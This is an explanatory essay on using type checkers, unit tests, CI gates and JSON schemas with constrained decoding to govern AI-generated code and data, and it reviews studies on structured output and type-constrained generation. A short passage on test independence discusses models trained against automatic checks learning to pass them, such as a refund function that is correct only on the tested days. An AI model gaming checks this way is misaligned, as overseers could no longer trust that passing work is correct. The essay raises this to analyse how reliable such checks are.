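# Type systems, unit tests and continuous integration as models for governing AI-generated work

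## What types, tests and release checks do in ordinary software

Software engineers use type systems, unit tests and continuous integration to decide whether code is fit to use. A type system sorts the values in a program into classes, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and a tool called a type checker rejects code that mixes them up. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. In continuous integration (CI), every programmer merges changes into a shared body of code at least daily, and each merge triggers an automatic build and test run. Large teams rely on these checks because nobody can read everything their colleagues write.

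Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, now write code too, and researchers and engineers have proposed governing the models' work in the same way. Sometimes the work is code and the proposal is literal. Often the proposal is an analogy, because the work is a customer's order, a research report or a series of actions by an AI agent (a model that calls tools and acts on the results), and the goal is an equivalent of a type error or a failing test. Whether the analogy is any good depends first on what the checks achieve in ordinary software, which is narrower than their reputation suggests.

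### One function, five checks

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of goods that come back within 30 days, half the price up to day 60, and nothing after that. An engineer turns the rule into a function, with prices in cents:

```
def refund(paid: int, days: int) -> int:
    if days <= 30:
        return paid
    if days <= 60:
        return paid // 2
    return 0
```

The shop's rule is a specification, a formal or informal statement of what counts as correct behaviour. The function is an artefact that may or may not satisfy it.

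The word `int` in the first line names a type, a class of values (here, whole numbers) with rules for how a program may use them. A type checker reads the code without running it, which makes it a static check. It rejects the call `refund("50.00", 12)`, which passes text instead of a number, and it catches the same mistake in every other call in the program, even one that runs only once a year. It accepts `refund(12, 5000)`, where somebody has swapped the price and the days, because both are whole numbers. A customer who paid 50 dollars then gets nothing back. The engineer can prevent this by declaring cents and days as different types. There is no such easy fix for a typo that turns 30 into 3, because both are whole numbers and an ordinary type system can't express which one the shop intended.

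A unit test would catch that slip because it is a dynamic check, which runs the function and checks the output. The engineer writes three tests for a purchase of 5,000 cents, expecting refunds of 5,000 on day 10, 2,500 on day 45 and 0 on day 90. With 3 in place of 30, the first test fails. But if the engineer had typed `days < 30` instead of `days <= 30`, all three would pass, and customers who returned a purchase on day 30 would get only half their money back. A fourth test, at day 30, would expose the fault, but someone has to think of writing it.

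Suppose the refund function, which works in cents, is connected to a payment service that works in dollars. Both pass their unit tests, but the customer receives 5,000 dollars for a 50-dollar coat. An integration test, which runs several parts together, would catch this and similar mix-ups by sending a refund through both programs and checking the balance of a test account. Integration tests are slower than unit tests, though, and seldom run against the real payment system. They usually run against a "fake", a simplified stand-in, so they miss faults that only the real system would trigger. In *Continuous Integration*, a chapter on how Google tests and releases its software, Tannenbaum describes fakes as cheaper to run but limited in their fidelity.

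Requests for refunds reach the shop as messages from a web form, and a type checker that did its work before the program started has no hold on data that arrive later. Engineers therefore validate each message against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a piece of data must have and the values each may take. The shop's schema might require an order number, an amount that is a whole number of cents and not negative, and a reason from a list of three: damaged, late or unwanted. A message with no order number fails, as does one with the amount "fifty". A neat, complete message asking for money back on somebody else's order passes. (The shop's program is running when this happens, but nobody runs the message, so for the message this is a static check.)

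The last safeguard is the CI gate, an automatic rule that blocks a change from merging or from release unless its checks pass. Fowler (2024) writes in *Continuous Integration*, a widely read guide to the practice, that "99.9% green is still red", meaning that one failing test is enough to stop the build. The gate prevents contributors from skipping the other checks. Tannenbaum considers this its main purpose, since the team no longer has to "just hope" that every contributor was careful. The gate tests nothing about refunds beyond what those checks cover, so it lets through any error they miss. It can also miss errors that appear only when changes are combined. For example, one engineer might change the refund function so that callers must subtract the shipping fee first, and fix all the existing callers, while a second engineer adds a new caller that same afternoon that does not subtract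 it. Each change passes alone, but the two together are wrong. Tannenbaum calls this a mid-air collision and reports that it happens most days at Google's scale.

### Sound, complete, and what a test can show

Engineers use two terms from logic to describe the ways a check can err. A checker is sound if it accepts nothing that breaks the rule and complete if it rejects nothing that obeys it. Meyer argues in *Soundness and Completeness* that both terms are meaningless until someone specifies the rule. Suppose a tool that looks for dead code, lines that can never run, wrongly marks a live line as dead. If the tool is meant to warn programmers about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. If a compiler uses the tool to decide which lines to delete, the same mistake makes the tool unsound, because the compiler deletes live code.

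It would be nice to have both properties. For any sufficiently interesting question about programs a result known as Rice's theorem rules that out, Meyer explains, and either one alone is trivially easy to get: reject everything and the checker is sound, accept everything and it is complete. Builders of real tools have to compromise. Meyer thinks a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, yet adds that false alarms "kill an analyzer", since people stop reading its warnings. And tools that go by the name of sound often are not, quite. Smaragdakis (2016), in the abstract of a talk on the subject, observed that static analyses with a soundness proof for a simplified language typically lose the property on the full one. (He also warned that people who work on dynamic analysis commonly use "sound" the other way round, for a tool that reports only true bugs.)

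*A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) contains the best-known soundness claim in programming, that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The claim covers two kinds of failure in a running program: a condition turns out to be something other than true or false, or the program tries to apply as a function something that is not one. In Milner's mathematics, an expression that fails in either way has the special value "wrong". The theorem is that if an expression has a certain type, its value belongs to that type. Since "wrong" belongs to no type, no well-typed expression can produce it. The theorem does not guarantee that a program computes what anybody wanted, and a refund function that returns 0 for every customer is well typed. It also does not guarantee that a program finishes, because in the same mathematics a computation that runs forever belongs to every type.

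Milner acknowledged that the system also rejects some useful programs. For instance, it rejects one that takes a single list-reversing function and applies it to a list of numbers and a list of words in the same call, even though the program would run without trouble. He did not know how much of a burden such rejections would be, but he reported that after nearly two years of use in a working language, the checker had become a "valuable filter" that trapped a significant share of programming errors.

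A test suite has the opposite profile. Measured against the shop's actual policy, a far more ambitious rule than Milner's, the engineer's three tests are not sound, because they accept the version with the day-30 fault. They are complete if the expected answers are right, since any version they reject breaks the policy. Dijkstra (1970) made the point about soundness in *Notes on Structured Programming*, writing that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

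Dijkstra based the sentence on a calculation. His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, and he asked how one could know that the circuit was correct. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, and any test would sample a negligible fraction too. Yet its users needed every product to be right, since they could not tell in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that one cannot convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look inside. In another paper, *Structured programming*, he drew the corollary that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone.

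"Never" is too strong for small cases. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. For the refund function, if no item costs more than 1,000 dollars and only one year matters, there are about 37 million pairs of price and day. A laptop can run them all in a minute or so, but somebody has to supply the right answer for each pair.

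In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. It can be an expected value in a test, a general rule (a refund never exceeds the price), a previous version of the program, or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define soundness and completeness for oracles just as for checkers, against a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. They note that nobody has access to this ground truth outside trivial cases. They also report that four decades of research have gone into generating test inputs automatically, and much less into deciding what the outputs should have been, so in most industrial testing a person still judges the results.

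### From untrusted programmers to untrusted models

All five checks on the refund function examine the code itself, so their result is the same whether it came from the head of engineering or a stranger. George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* uses this principle to protect a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The usual safeguard was a cryptographic signature showing who had made the program. Necula called this weak because it rests on "personal authority", and even trusted people make mistakes or act in bad faith. He proposed instead that the receiver publish a safety policy and the sender attach a mathematical proof that the program obeys it. A short, simple validator on the receiver's side checks the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, validation nearly always fails, and in the rare case where it succeeds, the altered program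 is still safe.

The argument for carrying such checks over to AI is that they govern work by examining it, without trusting whoever made it, so similar checks can govern the output of an AI model that nobody has much reason to trust. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this argument to code with proofs attached. He argues that it does not matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again. He would prefer such code to handwritten code. The difficulty then moves to knowing that the specification describes the property somebody wanted.

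*The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a paper on a codebase that AI agents extend, goes further and does without proof. It argues that if the tests are rigorous enough, the code can stay a black box that no human reads. As a practical reason for enforcement, it cites a 2025 finding that 36% of practitioners who generate code with AI skip quality assurance, and another 10% leave it to the AI that wrote the code. But Dijkstra thought it untenable to rely on tests while treating the code as a black box. The paper's remedy is to test from end to end against the real state of the world, where the author of the code cannot fake the outcome, but this does not reduce the number of cases that no test covers.

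Defenders of the argument also tend to overlook that engineering teams have never relied on automatic checks alone. They choose whom to hire, and colleagues review one another's changes, as Tannenbaum takes for granted at Google. So the good record of types and tests comes mostly from places where programmers were trying to do the job and someone else was checking their work. Experience with human programmers only partly shows how the same checks perform when neither condition holds.

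"AI output" can also mean several things that need separate treatment. If a model writes the shop's refund function, the result is ordinary code, and all five checks apply directly. If a model reads a customer's angry email and fills in the refund request, the output is data. A schema fits it well, but there is nothing to run, so there is no unit test in the ordinary sense. Thoughtworks' *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests* gives the example of a model that must label emails "Spam" or "Not Spam" but occasionally answers "Promotional". A list of permitted values would reject that answer, but it would not catch a genuine email from the bank labelled "Spam". The comparison with ordinary software is loosest when the shop puts an agent in charge of refunds, with access to the orders and the payment service, and wants to check the agent itself rather than each thing it produces. Engineers describe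 evals, which are scored tests over a set of cases, as unit tests for a model's behaviour, and Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, treat the agent as a program whose text is spread across prompts, tools and memory.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, is more optimistic. In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, he says that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what people can verify. In the 1980s, the jobs at risk were those like bookkeeping and typing, where one could write down the steps. A neural network instead learns a task by practice, and for that, he says, the task must be resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). The refund function meets all three conditions, but a decision on how generous the shop's refund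 policy should be meets none of them very well. Karpathy uses this to explain why models have progressed fast in mathematics and code and more slowly in work that calls for strategy or common sense.

If Karpathy is right, AI is at its best exactly where automatic checks exist, which helps anyone who wants to govern it with such checks. But his claim is about what models become good at, and for that a check need only score attempts well enough for a model to learn from them. A check used to accept finished work must meet a higher standard, because a model can become very good at passing a check that measures the wrong thing.

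### The five assumptions

The argument depends on five conditions. Correctness must be on record somewhere (stated correctness). What engineers check must be what later runs (fixed artefact). The same input must give the same result (repeatability). The author must not adapt to the check (independence). Parts that pass must combine into a whole that works (composition). Ordinary software falls short of all five, yet people fly in aircraft that run on it. AI falls short of them too, but that alone does not defeat the analogy, because the useful comparison is with software as it is.

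Correct behaviour is often not fully stated. The shop's rule looked complete, but programming it raised questions it did not answer, such as whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and how to round half of 3,333 cents. The code above rounds down, in the shop's favour, because the `//` operator does, and quite possibly nobody decided that it should. Barr and colleagues found 317 publications on oracles derived from formal specifications, the largest group in their survey, but remark that practitioners write test plans and do not often write specifications. In practice the tests become the specification by default. Where the tests don't cover a case, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the shop intended, and such a person will often have to judge a model's output too.

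The ideal of a fixed artefact has more institutional support. Tannenbaum describes how an automatic process at Google assembles a release candidate, a single unit of code with its configuration, and moves it through a series of test environments, ideally without rebuilding it. The configuration is included because "silly" configuration problems cause a large share of bugs in live systems. If the 30 in the refund rule sat in a settings file that a manager could edit after the tests had run, the shop could end up applying a rule that the tests had never checked. Even when the code and configuration stay fixed, the program's environment can change. Operating systems change, other teams release new versions of services the program calls, and a gradual rollout can leave two incompatible versions running side by side. Model-written code is no more exposed to these problems than other code, but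 an agent is harder to keep fixed because it may revise its own memory and instructions while it works, as Barke and Murali point out.

Tests give unrepeatable results more often than outsiders expect. If the refund function counts the days itself using the computer's clock, a test that passes at 11 p.m. may fail at midnight with no change to the code. Engineers call such tests flaky. Google's teams run them several times or suspend them while someone investigates, and where possible they make tests hermetic, meaning that the test environment is self-contained and depends on no outside service. Tannenbaum concedes that clocks, random numbers and the order in which parallel processes finish can still make a hermetic test unreliable. Engineers have long treated unrepeatable results as defects to fix, but variation is part of a language model's design. A model normally samples its answer from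 a range of likely ones, and Thoughtworks notes that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Once a model has written a function, that function is as repeatable as any other, though asking the model for it again may produce a different one.

Fowler illustrates independence with an imaginary imp that can make simple changes to the product, such as deleting a line or reversing a condition, but cannot touch the tests. If the test suite is good, any damage the imp does will make a test fail. Real programmers are less independent than the imp, since they usually write the tests for their own code, and Fowler prefers to write the test first and then just enough code to satisfy it. But the imp breaks things at random and does not study the tests to find out what they miss. A model's training can come closer to such study than anything a programmer does in a working day. In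 a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes a major new stage in making language models, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model practises against automatic checks and training strengthens whatever passes. The automatic checks that made Karpathy hopeful about code therefore also put independence in doubt.

How much this matters depends on the check. Necula's validator works even if the author adapts to it as hard as possible, because every program that passes obeys the safety policy, and the author can exploit only what the policy omits. Tests leave that same gap, and the author can also exploit any input nobody tried. A function that returned the right refund on days 10, 45 and 90 but refunded nothing on every other day would pass the engineer's three tests, though no human colleague would write it by accident.

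Composition was already a worry for Dijkstra. If each component of a program is correct with probability *p*, he reasoned, then a program of *N* components is correct with a probability of something like

*P* = *p*<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* at 0.99 and 100 components, *P* is about 0.37; with 1,000 components it is less than one in 20,000. The formula treats faults as independent and counts a program as a failure if any part is imperfect, so it underestimates the chance that software will be useful. It also leaves out faults between components, like the cents that were treated as dollars, which makes its estimate too high in that respect. Integration tests exist because components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Types give a stronger guarantee about combined parts. Milner's proof goes through the six ways of building an expression in his small language and shows for each that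 if the parts have the right types, so does the whole, so the guarantee holds for programs of any size. But it is a guarantee about whole numbers and lists, and to get one about refunds an engineer would first have to write the refund policy as a type.

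## Schemas as types for model output

A language model replies in text, and to a type checker all text has the same type. If the refund shop also takes orders by email and a model reads the emails, the ordering program needs something more definite. Usually it is an object in JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields:

```
{"item": "coat", "quantity": 2}
```

A schema for an order might require text for the item and a whole number for the quantity. The schema then works much like a type: if every reply satisfies it, the program can treat the replies as ordinary typed data and never has to handle an order without a quantity. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for programmers, advertises "reliable type-safety" on these grounds, with the caveat that the programmer must keep the schema consistent with the program's own types.

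### Asking, retrying and blocking

The simplest way to get such objects is to put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. This used to work badly. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its schema feature, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported that an older GPT-4 model scored under 40% on following complex schemas.

Newer models do better, and a program can check each reply and ask again when one fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied this loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model answered questions in three steps, with a separate schema for each step. Pydantic, a Python library that validates data, checked every reply. After a failure, the program sent back the error message and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of those failures. The three GPT-5.6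 models failed on 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 4.9%. With retries, 948 of 973 runs finished.

The most common failure was that the model wrapped its JSON in the marks that set off a block of code in a chat window, and this often hid a second error. When Verma stripped the wrapper, only 48.0% of these replies passed, and most of the others broke a length limit. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had the wrapper, and the error message said only that the text was not valid JSON, so any length problem went unreported until a later attempt. In all 24 cases where Haiku used up its retries, the first attempt had already exceeded the limit that the last one broke. Verma suggests removing the wrapper before composing the error message, but did not test whether this helps.

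Constrained decoding makes most retries unnecessary by blocking bad output while the model is writing. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, then an allowed token gets the new probability

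*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z*

Suppose a customer has ordered two coats and the model has just written `"quantity":`. With made-up probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `"two"` | 0.6 | 0 |
| `2` | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| `1` | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The schema blocks `"two"` because it is text. The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.4, so `2` gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and `1` gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. This raises the chance of a correct order that the program can use from 0.3 to 0.75, but it also raises the chance of an order for one coat from 0.1 to 0.25. Without the block, 60% of replies would have failed validation, which the program could detect. With it, every reply passes, including the quarter that are wrong, because the schema requires a number but doesn't check whether it matches the customer's order.

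Retrying until a reply passes would give the same 0.75 and 0.25. Over several tokens, though, the two methods can give different results, because blocking looks only one token ahead. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls it myopic. Suppose a customer returns a torn coat, and the schema allows the reasons "damaged", "late" and "unwanted". Without the schema, the model would write "unsatisfactory" 60% of the time, "damaged" 35% and "unwanted" 5%. If "un" is a token, the schema has to allow it, because "unwanted" starts with it. The model therefore writes "un" 65% of the time, and after that only "wanted" can follow. The shop records 65% of such coats as unwanted, whereas retrying would have given 12.5%. Sampling exactly from the retry distribution is intractable in general, Lee and colleagues note, though several groups have published approximations.

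Blocking invalid tokens has to be fast, since a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), Willard and Louf translate the required pattern into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them, and work out in advance which tokens may follow in each state. The software can then look up the permitted tokens instead of testing every one. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe the aim as ensuring that the model's partial output can still be completed in the requested format.

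Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises that constrained decoding will "guarantee schema-compliant responses". OpenAI makes a similar promise for its own models, except when the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit halfway through an object. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states the guarantee more exactly: if the implementation is free of errors, any completed output obeys the grammar. This doesn't guarantee that the output will ever be completed or that it will mean the right thing, and Milner's theorem about well-typed programs left the same two questions open.

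### How often valid data are wrong

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measures the gap between valid and correct output with OrderBench, a test of 300 orders to a restaurant with a seven-item menu. For each order, the model must return an object that records whether to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. The cases include negated extras, allergies and dishes that are not on the menu, and Li hand-coded the right answer for each. Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it as well. An answer counts as correct only if the decision, items, sizes, extras and stated allergies all match Li's exactly. It counts as unsafe if the model accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something the restaurant does not offer.

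| Model | Schema | Valid | Correct | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | in prompt | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | in prompt | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | in prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | in prompt | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
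| Gemma-2-2B | enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcement made every answer valid. It also made the two smallest models safer by 3 to 5 percentage points. It barely changed how often the answers were correct, and the small drop for GPT-OSS could easily be due to chance. When a customer wrote "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles", Gemma returned a well-formed, accepted order for the noodles. When another customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 returned a quantity of 2, both with avocado.

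Li warns against reading these rates as forecasts for a real restaurant. The orders come from templates, the menu is tiny, and each case is a single message, so a model that asks for clarification never gets a reply. The models are small by 2026 standards, and the scoring is harsh, since leaving out a default size makes an order incorrect. The order of the object's fields may also have hurt performance. Li lists the decision first and the reasons last, so a model that fills them in that order decides before writing any reasons.

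Bigger models narrow the gap but don't close it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a document, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their replies with an answer prepared by people. The best model got 83.0% of the values right on text passages, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. The models received the images and audio as text transcripts, so the drop reflects long and messy documents, not difficulty processing pictures or sound. On text, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time but got every value right in only about 49% of its replies. In one reply about a meeting, a model gave the target market's age as "25 to 35" where the transcript had 15 to 35, an error that schema validation would not detect.

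Here too the scoring exaggerates the problem. "United States" gets no credit where the expected answer is "American", and neither does a correct list in a different order. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. One of them, which came sixth overall, was the benchmark developers' own. Still, better enforcement would not have helped much. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values in three models changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid replies with enforcement than without it, 80.8% against 86.9%. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may be the cause, because an object cut off partway is invalid. *STAGE* (2026) similarly reports that enforcement improved the structure of output from a small model, Qwen3-4B, but not the accuracy of its values, while training the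 model on the task raised value accuracy by 22 points.

The evidence is thinner for newer models. Verma's study includes GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 but checks only whether replies obey the schema. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) checks correctness, but on an easy task. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 labelled all of them correctly when the schema contained the definitions. Lin then put correct definitions in the prompt and swapped around those in the schema. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 52.5% to 7%.

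A schema's descriptions act as further instructions to the model, so rewriting them can change its output, whereas rewriting the comment beside a type doesn't change what a program does. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that even field names affect the output, because the model writes each name before its value. An engineer who tidies up a schema may therefore change the answers, and has reason to run the tests again.

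### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Requiring a model to follow a JSON schema might also make it reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama-3-8B averaged 75% on grade-school maths problems in free text and 49% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. One cause was clear in another test, where the model had to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 reply gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help produce the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, probably because it narrowed the choice of answers.

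Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. He objected that the prompts being compared were different, and that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or any particular tool. He rewrote the prompts and repeated three of the tests on Llama-3-8B, and structured output scored slightly higher each time, for example 78% to 77% on the maths problems. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling but still held that structure can hurt performance.

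The dispute was partly about scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second model to find the answer in each reply, so free-text answers were not penalized for odd formatting. When Kurt rescored one set of their recorded replies with a strict pattern, accuracy dropped from 57% to 35%. In the coat example, the unblocked model's accuracy is 0.9 for a reader who understands `"two"` but 0.3 for a program that needs a number. Blocking yields 0.75, which is worse for the reader but much better for the program.

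A proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, depends on the same choice. Blocking divides the probability of the correct answer by *Z* at each step. *Z* is never greater than 1, so the probability never falls. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, that the reasoning is already finished, and that a right answer in an unusable format counts as wrong. The last assumption is fair when a program will use the data. In experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, blocking matched or beat free output as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

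Other recent studies separate the losses caused by requesting a format from those caused by blocking. Lee and colleagues compared the same prompts with and without blocking. On six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking accounted for 1.6. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy from the request. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse on three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while blocking lowered it by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 on Qwen3-8B. The cause seems to differ from model to model, so a team that wants to know what causes the losses in its own model has to measure them.

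Difficulty also matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on competition maths with a long schema that required the known values, the approach and every step with a verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema. Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it, but only to 80.7% with a prose prompt that requested the same content. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that ran out of tokens, which may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no loss in the same model with lighter schemas. Token limits don't explain every loss, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with plenty of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, lost 5 points on a harder competition, a difference of seven questions out of 133.

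There is less dispute about how to fix the problem than about the problem itself. When Fan let the models reason in free text first and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku regained about 80% of what it had lost, and Lee and colleagues got similar results. Lin gained 15 to 24 points just by adding a required reasoning field before the label. A format does the most harm when it leaves the model no room to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's problems in free text but only 10% when it had to answer immediately with a function call. Since the program needs only the final object, an engineer loses little by leaving everything before it unconstrained.

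### What richer types can add

"A whole number" is a loose description of a refund. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, and for a refund *r* in cents it could be

{ *r* : int | 0 < *r* ≤ *total* }

which means all whole numbers above zero and no larger than the order total. It rules out negative refunds and refunds larger than the purchase. Programming languages with refinement types can check such conditions before a program runs. For model output, the nearest equivalent is a schema with limits on its values.

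Such limits can make answers more accurate as well as better formed. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer to a whole number from 0 to 999 for one maths competition, and to exactly four letters for the puzzle about last letters. Restrictions like these raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points and helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone, because excluding wrong answers leaves more probability for the right one.

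Current tools support this only in part. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, Claude's schema mode does not support limits on numbers or on the length of text, so the shop's program would have to check "above zero" after the model has finished. The upper limit is awkward for another reason: it changes with every order, so the engineer must either generate a new schema each time or check the amount in code. Some of Verma's rules compare one field with another, for example a stated number of facts with the length of the list. JSON Schema has no way to express these, and Pydantic applied them to the finished object. (Researchers have gone further for program code and enforce a language's type rules while a model writes it.)

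A stricter type also rejects more good answers. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to begin with a letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, which a GPT-5.6 model had accurately derived from a name that was a street address. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were texts slightly over a character limit, and all 18 of these passed when Verma rechecked the same replies against looser limits. A type checker is called incomplete if it rejects valid programs, and these rules were incomplete in the same sense because they rejected answers that met the pipeline's needs.

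A rule that is too strict causes a visible failure under validation but a wrong answer under constrained decoding, because the model has to produce something that fits. Suppose a customer asks for 60 dollars back on a 50-dollar coat because she also paid for shipping. If the refund type allows at most 50 dollars, the model will return some amount up to 50, and nobody will learn that there was a dispute. The schema therefore needs an option for requests that don't fit, such as a value that refers the case to a person. OrderBench had such an option, but the models often failed to use it. When a customer ordered a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant does not offer, Qwen3 accepted the order instead of asking for clarification. Li concludes that a schema cannot prevent this, but a stricter one could, by listing the permitted extras for each dish. However, if the model had already written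 that it accepted the order, it would then have to pick another extra or leave the pineapple out, and the customer would get a burger she didn't order.

Li recommends a second check that uses ordinary code to compare the finished object with the menu and the safety policy, and rejects the order if it finds a problem. This would stop the satay noodles, as long as the model had recorded the peanut allergy. But in 4.7% of the OrderBench cases with an enforced schema, the model recorded the customer's allergies incorrectly. If an allergy is missing altogether, the object is identical to a valid order from a customer without that allergy, so type checking can't detect the error.

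Refunds have the same weakness. A type can relate the amount to the order total because both are in the shop's records, but it cannot express that the customer asked for that amount, because her request exists only in her email. The shop could require the model to quote the sentence it relied on, and a program could confirm that the sentence appears in the email. A person or another model would still have to judge whether "I'd settle for half" justifies a refund of 2,500 cents, because that depends on what she meant.

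## Type checking of AI-written programs and proofs

When a model writes a program, a type checker can examine the code exactly as it would examine a person's. Engineers still have to choose when to run it. They can let the model finish and then check the result, or they can add type rules to constrained decoding and block every token that would lead to a type error. Blocking looks attractive because type errors are so common. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that they made up 94% of the errors that kept model-written TypeScript from compiling, while mistakes in grammar made up only 6%. (TypeScript is the web language JavaScript with types added. A compiler checks a program and translates it into a form that can run.)

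### Checking an unfinished program

An ordinary type checker expects a complete program and rejects nearly every unfinished one, so it can't help to choose the next token. Constrained decoding needs to know whether the text so far could still grow into a well-typed program. If *L* is the set of well-typed programs and *s* is the text so far, the software should allow *s* whenever

there is some text *t* such that *s* followed by *t* is in *L*.

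In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text represents a whole number. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. Although `parseInt` requires text as its first argument, this isn't an error yet, because the model could still turn `num` into text before it closes the bracket.

To check whether such a route exists, the software searches a graph in which each node is a type and each link is an operation that leads from one type to another. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to text. The software therefore allows `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`, which is how the open model CodeLlama 34B continued when unconstrained. Operations can be chained without end, so the search has to be limited, and it skips the most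 complicated types. The search is sound, since it never approves a type the model cannot reach, but incomplete, since it may block a token that had a valid continuation.

Mündler and colleagues tested this on six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. When the models wrote programs from scratch, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Ensuring perfect syntax alone would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Generation took 39% longer on one collection and 52% longer on the other.

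The share of programs that passed their unit tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Only 17 of that model's 636 programs had failed to compile, so fixing all of them could have added at most 2.7 percentage points.

### When the checker rejects good programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same type checker on the same six models and got the opposite result. They generated ten programs for each HumanEval problem at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens), and did the same on MBPP for the strongest and weakest models. Programs generated without constraints passed more unit tests in every comparison, though two of the differences could have been due to chance. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B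 solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

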